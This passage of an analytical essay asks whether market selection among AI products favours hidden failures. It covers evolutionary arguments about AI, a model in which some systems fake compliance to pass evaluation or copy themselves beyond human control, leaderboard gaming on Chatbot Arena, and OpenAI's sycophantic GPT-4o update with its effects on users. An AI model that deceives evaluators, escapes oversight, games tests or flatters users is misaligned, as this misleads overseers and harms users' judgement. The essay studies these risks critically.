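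So an AI product can evolve only through its new versions, and how much they inherit varies widely. A customer who adapts an open model keeps nearly all of it, while a developer who trains a new model may keep only the data and methods. The prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market fell in between, since each copy was a rewording. Hendrycks holds that any resemblance between versions is enough for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that developers borrow so freely from rivals, and redesign so much at once, that lines of descent mix and natural selection weakens. Borrowing can still spread a hidden failure, since imitators may copy a rival's faults too.

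The number of generations matters too. Hendrycks imagines millions or billions of AI generations within a human lifetime, which would require systems that modify themselves without a round of purchases between generations. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and estimate that it takes roughly three months to a year, which gives 10 to 40 generations in ten years. A trait that grows 3 percent faster per generation than its rivals would become about 3.3 times as common relative to them after 40 generations. That is enough to change the mix of products on the market, but probably not to produce an elaborate way of hiding faults.

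### Dogs, airliners and potatoes

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that people decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, did not descend from GPT-4 through unguided competition. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that standard AI systems are domesticated.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, which dog breeding also meets. He then concludes that AI systems will become selfish and hungry for power, but that is what one expects from blind selection, where no one chooses which individuals reproduce. Breeders who want gentle dogs do not breed from dogs that attack people, and over many generations they get meek, obedient animals. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends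 on what the breeder wants, so domesticated does not mean safe. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal machines.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this in an appendix. He wrote that people may nominally make the choices, but competition pushes them to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development can count as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer with two industries that became safer under competition, aviation and nuclear power. In aviation, passengers want safe flights, regulators set standards, and courts hold airlines liable. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

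That is good evidence against the idea that competition always erodes safety. But plane crashes are obvious, so the example shows what breeders can do about failures they can see. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Charles Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". They also mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by reactivating a dormant gene they knew nothing about. They use such accidents to argue that people have long bred things they did not understand, and that doing so need not produce selfishness. That is true, but the potatoes also show that a product can harm people without being selfish.

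Their argument therefore weakens Hendrycks's forecast of power-hungry AI more than it weakens the narrower claim about undetected failure. They consider an AI system that knows how humans select and hides its motives, and they reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, when selfishness is what needs explaining. An ordinary fault can survive selection without any motive to hide if the breeder doesn't check for it.

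### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. One example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception emerged there although nobody had selected for them.

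The three also doubt that a breeder can stay in control. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, writes in its summary *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that animal breeders have selected for traits that leave their control intact, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may erode control. Imperfect control will then favour the systems that are best at escaping it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and his co-authors conclude that people must keep complete and centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems.

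Boudry's critics object that his picture of domestication assumes a single breeder, in passages of their paper that he quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Anyone can copy and modify an open model, so hobbyists, customers and competitors all do some of the selecting. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without central direction, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one dangerous type. This reply is persuasive about power-seeking but less so about hidden faults, because breeders who want quite different things can miss the same fault and so all keep it.

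The biologists also point out that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but platforms then select for engagement, and markets may reward an early launch over a safe one. Boudry still calls this breeding and attributes the harm to people who want profit, as when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. That argument may settle whether to call the process evolution, but it doesn't make the product less harmful.

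Boudry has a better reply on cognitive ability. Programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass any grandmaster without having become harder to control. However, a chess program is a narrow tool, and an agent with access to a company's files can go wrong in more ways. Boudry adds that developers train against deceptive behaviour when they find it, so deception has so far been a disadvantage, but this applies only to the deception they find.

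The two sides also disagree about how close current methods are to an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, and the more successful versions become the parents of new ones. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step toward open-ended evolution. Boudry considers it breeding, because humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents become parents. If he is right, the outcome depends on what those tests miss.

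Boudry then submitted a condensed version of his essay to PNAS as a comment, as he relates in *What Does AI Want?*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) published their answer, *Reply to Boudry*, on 2 July 2026. They note that he agrees with them about the danger of uncontrolled evolution and thinks only that they overstate how near it is. They invoke the precautionary principle of the Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a reason to act before the question is settled, but it does not help settle it. A week later, Rana and Singh (2026) complained in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

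Undetected failures can arise without an ecosystem. Even if Boudry is right that AI products are bred, the breeders make mistakes, and one can work out what kinds of system those mistakes favour.

### A breeder who judges imperfectly

Lo and Zhao, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did this with a small model. In it, people evaluate AI systems and restrict the copying of those they judge to be "self-directed", meaning that the system puts all its resources into copying itself and none into serving humans. The penalty π, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its copies that a system loses if judged self-directed. The evaluators misjudge a system with probability ε. The model has four types of system, each of which passes its behaviour on to its copies.

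| Type | Behaviour | Growth factor, divided by m |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Serves only its own replication | 1 − (1 − ε)π |
| Compliant | Really helps humans, at a cost c | (1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Display | Stays self-directed but pays c_D to look compliant | 1 − c_D |
| Escape | Pays c_E to copy itself outside human control | 1 − c_E |

Here m is the number of copies that a self-directed system would leave in the next generation if nobody penalized it. The type with the highest growth factor eventually takes over. The type that matters most for hidden failure is display, which means passing an evaluation without having the quality it is meant to detect.

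Compliance outgrows plain self-direction when (1 − c)(1 − επ) is greater than 1 − (1 − ε)π. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in π gives a lower bound on the penalty:

π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε).

Compliance must also outgrow display and escape. Let k be the smaller of their two costs. The condition is then (1 − c)(1 − επ) > 1 − k, which gives an upper bound:

π < (k − c) / (ε(1 − c)).

Lo and Zhao illustrate this with a compliance cost of 0.10, an error rate of 0.10, a display cost of 0.15 and an escape cost of 0.20. With these values, real compliance wins only between a lower bound of 0.10/0.81, or about 0.123, and an upper bound of 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556.

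They compare three penalties. At 0.1, self-directed systems have a growth factor of 0.910 (in units of m) and compliant ones 0.891, so the penalty is too weak to make helping worthwhile. At 0.3, self-directed systems fall to 0.730, and compliant ones have the highest growth factor, at 0.873. At 0.9, self-directed systems fall to 0.190 and compliant ones to 0.819, so display has the highest, at 0.850. The growth factors for display and escape are the same at all three penalties, and escape's, at 0.800, is never the highest.

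A harsher penalty favours display because it also falls on compliant systems that are wrongly judged. At a penalty of 0.9, a compliant system can expect to lose 9 percent of its copies to wrong verdicts, on top of the 10 percent it loses by helping. A display system loses 15 percent but never gets a bad verdict.

The model uses one error rate for two mistakes, missing a self-directed system and wrongly punishing a compliant one. Missing a self-directed system raises the lower bound, and a larger penalty can make up for that, as with liability for failures that are seldom discovered. Only wrongful punishment creates the upper bound, so if evaluators never punished compliant systems, no penalty would be too harsh in this example.

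With a single error rate and the same costs, the upper bound exceeds 1 when the rate is below about 5.6 percent, so even the maximum penalty is safe. The two bounds cross at about 27 percent, and above that rate no penalty makes compliance win. The cost of display matters just as much. If it fell from 0.15 to 0.11, the upper bound would drop to 0.111, below the lower bound. This cost presumably falls as developers become familiar with a test.

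The upper bound also rests on Lo and Zhao's assumption that evaluators never catch a display system. Suppose they caught and penalized one display system in ten, the same rate at which they wrongly punish compliant ones. Compliance would then beat display however large the penalty, because it is cheaper and carries the same risk of punishment. In this example, occasional checks that a system cannot prepare for would achieve more than harsher punishment.

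At a penalty of 0.9, display grows about 3.8 percent faster per generation than compliance. Starting from one display system for every 99 compliant ones, display would need about 124 generations to become as common as compliance, which is 31 years even with a new generation every three months. Evaluators would have time to change their tests, but a company that puts thousands of variants through the same test in a month faces no such delay.

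### When shared failures favour helpful systems

The central result of Lo and Zhao's paper suggests the opposite. Copies of one model share the same weights and often the same data centres, so a single fault can stop them all at once. If people then restore only the copies that had been helping them, being helpful protects a copy from staying shut down.

Take the simplest case, in which copies cannot restart themselves and people restore only the helpful ones. A shared failure strikes with probability p in each generation, and helping costs a fraction c of a copy's offspring in normal times. If a fraction f of the copies help, the population after a failure is proportional to f, and its growth in a normal generation is proportional to 1 − cf. Long-run growth depends on the average of the logarithms,

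p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf),

which is largest when f = p/c, or when every copy helps if p is greater than c. With p at 0.05 and c at 0.10, half the copies help. A family of copies that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out.

The insurance loses value if people restore the wrong copies or if the copies can recover without help. If people restore 90 percent of the helpful copies but also 10 percent of the others, the best share of helpers falls from 50 to 38 percent. If the copies can also restore themselves at a fifth of the human capacity, it falls to 14 percent. If people restore less than about 74 percent of the helpful copies, and correspondingly more of the unhelpful ones, selection favours no helping at all, even when copies cannot restore themselves.

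Customers deciding which suppliers to go back to after an outage might do something similar, but they would need to know which products had served them well. Lo and Zhao assume that display can fool the evaluation before release but not the people who later decide what to restore. A failure that stays undetected in use breaks this assumption. Telling good systems from bad also takes effort and benefits everyone, so people are tempted to leave it to others.

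In a companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) state that selection produces good conduct only to the extent that the environment actually rewards it, and that a badly designed environment can teach bad conduct just as effectively.

The models are much simpler than any market. The calculation of the penalty bounds leaves out shared failures and rewards for good service, and it assumes that no type of system can change or improve, so it describes how existing behaviours spread but not how new ways of hiding arise. The insurance result assumes that copies act independently. If they all act alike, the family can no longer hedge, and selection favours either full helpfulness or none. Lo and Zhao say that the quantities in their model are hard to estimate and that their thresholds are "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts". They also leave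 out the companies that build and sell the systems, which can respond to a bad verdict by repairing the product, redesigning it to pass the test or disputing the result.

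## A public ranking of chatbots that developers learned to win

Chatbot Arena is an influential website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, and some developers tailored their submissions to it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena.

### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a question, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes for model A, model B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, blind voting prevents a model's reputation from influencing the vote. Visitors also write their own questions, so a developer cannot simply train a model on the answers, as it could with a fixed exam.

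Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates competitors' strength from the results of their pairwise contests. If model A's score is D points above model B's, A's expected share of the votes, leaving out ties, is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64 percent of the votes. The leaders are usually much closer than that. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then in first place had a win rate of only 58 percent against the one in twentieth.

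Small leads still matter commercially, because few buyers can test dozens of models themselves. Hays and colleagues write that consumers, investors and developers, among others, treat a place in the ranking as a sign of quality. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

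### Private tests and a head start in data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused the site of favouring a few large developers. They had examined 2 million battles (the site's term for its contests) and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the site, and they had begun asking questions when one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles.

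Their best-known finding is that a developer could privately test unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each one scored and publish only the version it liked best. In battles from January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Including the separate ranking for models that handle images, Meta's total was 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

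Large developers also received more data, since every battle can give a developer a real visitor's question. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 percent. Old questions help a developer prepare for new ones because some questions recur. In January, visitors repeated 7.3 percent of the questions from December 2024 word for word.

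To measure how much such data helps, the team trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the site. They then tested each against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
|---|---|---|
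| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate doubled while the exam score stayed about the same or fell slightly. This looks like a small Goodhart effect, although a multiple-choice exam covers only part of what buyers want, and the model may have improved at conversation in ways the exam doesn't measure.

Arena disputed much of the paper. It said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies tested more because they built more. It showed strong models more often to give visitors better answers. It also objected that the ArenaHard experiment had involved no human voters, and that Singh and colleagues had undercounted open models, whose share it put at 40.9 percent. The two sides' figures for open models barely differ, because Singh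 and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 percent, and adding them to the 29.7 percent gives 38.6.

### Picking the best of 27

Suppose a developer enters 27 versions that visitors like equally well. Their scores will still differ, because each is based on a limited number of votes. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single score has about a 1 in 44 chance of being at least two standard errors too high. Among 27 scores, the chance that at least one is that much too high is 46 percent, and the highest score is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true level.

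With n votes in close contests, a model's share of the votes has a standard error of about 50/√n percentage points. Near an even split, each additional percentage point adds about 7 points to the score, so the score's standard error is roughly 347/√n. That is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | Points, at 1,000 votes each | Points, at 3,000 votes each |
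|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly answered that the margins of error overlapped. With margins that wide, identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about one time in four. But a developer who can choose which score to publish will publish 1069, and can therefore raise its published score through random noise alone.

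The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer could gain. Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, though a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10. Arena said that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table. Arena is right about the gain from luck alone. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require a spread of about 27 points, four times the noise of 3,000 votes, so visitors would have to actually prefer some versions to others.

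Versions of a model may well differ in true appeal. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059. Suppose the versions' true appeal varies with a standard deviation of 10 points and each version gets 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 27 versions will then score about 24 points above the average version. About 7 of those points come from luck, and the other 17 or so reflect a real preference that new visitors would share.

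Fresh votes remove the luck, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, but leave the other 17 points in place. Arena regards those points as a benefit, because a good test should help developers find their best model. They benefit buyers only to the extent that the answers visitors like in a short exchange are the answers buyers need.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for the middle-sized model, Maverick. The announcement, which Willison reproduced, said the score belonged to "an experimental chat version". That version briefly ranked second, according to *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026), but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

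The site then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement Willison quoted on 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. The downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd after the site added it, according to a user's post of 11 April that appears in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

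Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not tell whether the experimental Maverick was the best of the 27. But luck could hardly explain a difference of thirty places. In their own test, two different versions scored 38 points apart and ranked only nine places apart.

Ferrara compares the episode to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. The comparison is loose because Maverick had no such mechanism. Instead, Meta submitted one model for testing and released another, which its announcement partly disclosed. But in both cases outsiders exposed the company by testing the product that customers received.

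### One company's choice and everyone's ranking

Meta's submission was one company's decision, and a rule can forbid it. In an ecosystem-level Goodhart effect, a high ranking becomes a worse guide to quality across all developers, even if each of them behaves reasonably.

Luck can inflate the top score even without private testing. If many developers submit one model each, and several of the models are about equally good, the top model probably ranks first partly by chance. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on 14 fixed benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the leading score of 79.2 percent was 0.9 percentage points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

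Private testing inflates scores further, and competition encourages developers to copy it because those that don't lose places to those that do. If every developer picked the best of 27 versions using the same number of votes, all the scores would be too high by about the same amount and the order would hardly change. The ranking becomes less accurate when only some developers can do this, and a small laboratory is unlikely to have 27 versions to enter.

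More seriously, all the developers may have learned to please the site's visitors in ways that buyers do not value. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, followed 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026. With each new release, developers tended to improve most in the categories, such as coding or creative writing, where they had been furthest behind the best rival. For every 10 points further behind they had been, they improved by 4.8 points more on average. From July 2024, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 percent.

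Some differences between developers persisted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed relatively strong or relatively weak in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always better at creative writing than its overall level would suggest.

Developers competing for places in a shared ranking would behave like this, but so would developers who were simply fixing their weak points, and Raman and colleagues do not claim that the ranking caused the pattern. Their scores also come from Arena's own votes, so a fault that visitors overlook would not show up in them. There is good evidence that luck inflates leading scores, whoever the leader is. There is much less evidence that developers as a group drifted toward visitors' taste in ways that hurt buyers, and it consists mainly of one experiment with a small model and one notorious submission.

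### Repairs, and the ranking in late 2026

The organizers had started to correct for visitors' taste before Llama 4. In August 2024 they introduced style control, which adds the differences in length and formatting between two answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation. The calculation then estimates how much voters reward longer answers, headings, lists and bold text, and removes that effect from the scores. Style control can correct only for features that someone has thought to count, and a confident tone is much harder to count than headings. It may also penalize models for giving long answers to questions that need them.

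Arena also changed its rules. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's rules as of 30 April 2026 no longer include that threshold (Arena, 2026). Under these rules, any score based on pre-release votes is preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. Developers cannot stop a public model's test once it has begun, and they must keep the model available for at least 30 days after launch.

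Developers may still test several versions of a model and receive the results privately, under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every result and to limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, such as three.

Hays and colleagues point out that private testing gives a model no advantage from luck if the site counts only votes cast after release. If the site pools old and new votes, the advantage shrinks more slowly. A lucky excess of 13 points from 3,000 votes would still be about 8 points after 2,000 more.

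A developer can also raise its chance of a lucky high score by publicly releasing several nearly identical models. In simulations based on Arena's scores of 1 January 2026, Hays and colleagues found that one extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. They propose that each developer rank its own models in advance, and that no model be allowed to score higher than one its developer ranked above it. A lucky score for a second copy then cannot improve the developer's best place. The method works less well if developers misjudge their own models, so Hays and colleagues also propose a version that ignores a developer's ranking wherever the votes are clear enough.

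Buyers can also compare the ranking with what other customers use. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 points of Arena's leader received 70 percent of the traffic. Either the ranking reflects what users find good in practice, or users choose models by their rank. A 150-point band can also include a great many models.

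By November 2026, the top models' scores were extremely close. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points in the week of 16 to 22 November, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503, only 2 points ahead of tenth. An extra 13 points, which the best of 27 versions could gain by luck on 3,000 votes, would have lifted the seventh-placed model to third. But the formula predicts that voters would prefer the leader to the tenth-placed model only about 54 percent of the time, so a buyer loses little by treating the top ten as roughly equal.

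Arena has become a business that sells evaluations to developers it ranks. Its annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, as Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October. Selling to these developers gives Arena a reason to keep them content, but also a reason to protect its reputation, because its evaluations would be hard to sell if people stopped trusting its ranking.

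Arena launched an alignment ranking with its October funding round. The ranking checks whether models take actions the user did not ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). A visitor comparing two answers could easily miss all of these failures.

### How long buyers were misled

Maverick's score misled people for about a week. Meta had made the model's weights public, so anyone could compare the released version with the one that had been ranked, and rivals had a strong incentive to do so. A similar substitution might have gone undetected for longer if customers could reach the model only through its developer's servers.

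A competitor's suspicions started the inquiry by Singh and colleagues, much as people who expect markets to correct themselves would predict, but private testing had gone on for at least a year before they drew wide attention to it. Even so, luck probably added only 10 to 25 points to any one score, and the excess faded as votes came in. Buyers who relied on the ranking may have picked a slightly worse model, a small loss when the leading models are so close.

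An inflated score also differs from a hidden failure. Nobody showed that Maverick made mistakes its users failed to notice. It was less appealing than its advertised score suggested, and a customer could discover that by using it. To show that the ranking favours hidden failures, someone would have to check the winning answers for errors and find that voters reward answers containing errors they missed. Nobody could learn this from the votes alone, because a visitor who overlooks a mistake votes as if it were not there.

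## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and within days users were complaining that it praised almost anything they wrote. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this is inaccurate or against their interests. OpenAI had trained the model on its own customers' ratings, a step beyond Chatbot Arena, where visitors' ratings only give a developer a place in a ranking.

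### How the update passed its tests

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, as in the training method that Wentworth criticized, but combines several scores, called reward signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

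Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the other signals together score the flattering one 3 points higher. If the primary signal has 70 percent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 1.4 to 0.9. Now suppose two changes each lower that weight by 8 percentage points. Either change alone lowers it to 62 percent, and the candid answer still wins, by 1.24 to 1.14, so testing the changes separately would reveal no problem. Together they lower it to 54 percent, and the flattering answer wins by 1.38 to 1.08.

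OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. Results generally looked good on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

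The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI had trained the model to earn users' approval, and the test partly measured that same approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

New York Times reporters later gave a harsher account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary of their investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, but the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's summary reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success.

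### Four days in public

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Users had meanwhile been posting examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats one from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

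The public was more likely than the A/B test to catch the flattery, partly because it included far more users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. If one user in 100,000 would recognize the flattery and complain about it publicly, a test with 10,000 users would have about a 10 percent chance of including even one such person, while 500 million users would include about 5,000. People who see a posted conversation are also better placed to judge it than the person who had it, because flattery is easier to recognize when the bad idea being praised is someone else's.

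Selecting for approval favored the flaw twice, in training and in the decision to launch. The public then noticed it, and OpenAI removed it within a week. This supports the view that markets correct themselves, although the correction did not depend on customers leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit", where dissatisfied customers go elsewhere, from "voice", where they stay and complain, and in this case voice was enough.

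But users noticed a sudden change, which they could see by comparing the new model with the one they had used the week before. Nobody had a similar comparison for the sycophancy that was already there. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and it did not claim that the earlier version it restored was free of sycophancy.

Serious failures could also look like success. The Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, a month before the update, company leaders received a wave of emails from people who had had incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person did. The Decoder describes these emails as a warning sign that sounded like positive feedback. The Times reporters identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during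 conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases don't measure the effect of the April update or show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, but they do indicate that users may have rated the most dangerous conversations highly.

### Customers who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default and withdrew the older model from most users without notice. Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August it was available again to all paying users, according to posts that Willison (2025) reproduced. This time some customers had also begun to cancel their subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025).

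The protesters had reasons beyond any wish to be flattered. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work, often creative work. Many objected above all to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, a tiny and vocal part of ChatGPT's users.

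OpenAI gave these customers the model back but soon restricted it. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the head of ChatGPT confirmed in late September that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

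In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates demand, since free users could not choose the model and OpenAI had made it less available in the conversations where many of its admirers valued it most. According to OpenAI's help page, some business and education customers kept access to it in customized chatbots until 3 April.

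GPT-4o's popular traits continued in later models after the model was retired. OpenAI wrote that feedback from the people who missed GPT-4o's warmth had "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This is a clear case of a developer carrying a trait into later models because customers liked it, which the argument about spreading flaws requires. Whether anything harmful carried over too depends on whether a model can be warm without agreeing too readily. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that users' attachment can also make later corrections harder, because a developer that wants to make a model safer must expect its most loyal customers to resist.

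### Can a trait that customers want be an undetected failure?

A chatbot fails when a user wants sound advice, gets agreement instead and cannot tell. Giving a warm chatbot to someone who wants one is not a failure. Users may easily see the flattery but not its effect on their judgement, and only that effect would count as undetected.

The best evidence on this comes from a Stanford University group. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

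The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39 percent of cases and the models in about 87 percent. (The paper's headline figure of "49% more often than humans" seems to mean percentage points.) The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these writers had, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. On statements that described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

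These rates leave out every answer that did not clearly endorse or reject the action. For the advice requests, only 885 of a typical model's 3,027 answers counted, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a quarter of all its answers. Cheng and colleagues report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. The Reddit comparison is also tilted against the models, because the researchers chose only posts with a human approval rate of zero, and even an unbiased judge who made random mistakes would have scored above that. Still, a competent judge would be unlikely to reach 51 percent through random mistakes alone.

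In each experiment, some participants got replies that approved of the user's behaviour and others got replies that disapproved. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from Reddit and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

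| Rating | Written dilemma (804 people) | Written dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the approving chatbot more. When participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma, they apologized or admitted fault in 75 percent of cases after a disapproving reply and in 50 percent after an approving one. Participants rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI than when they believed it came from a human, but it influenced them just as much.

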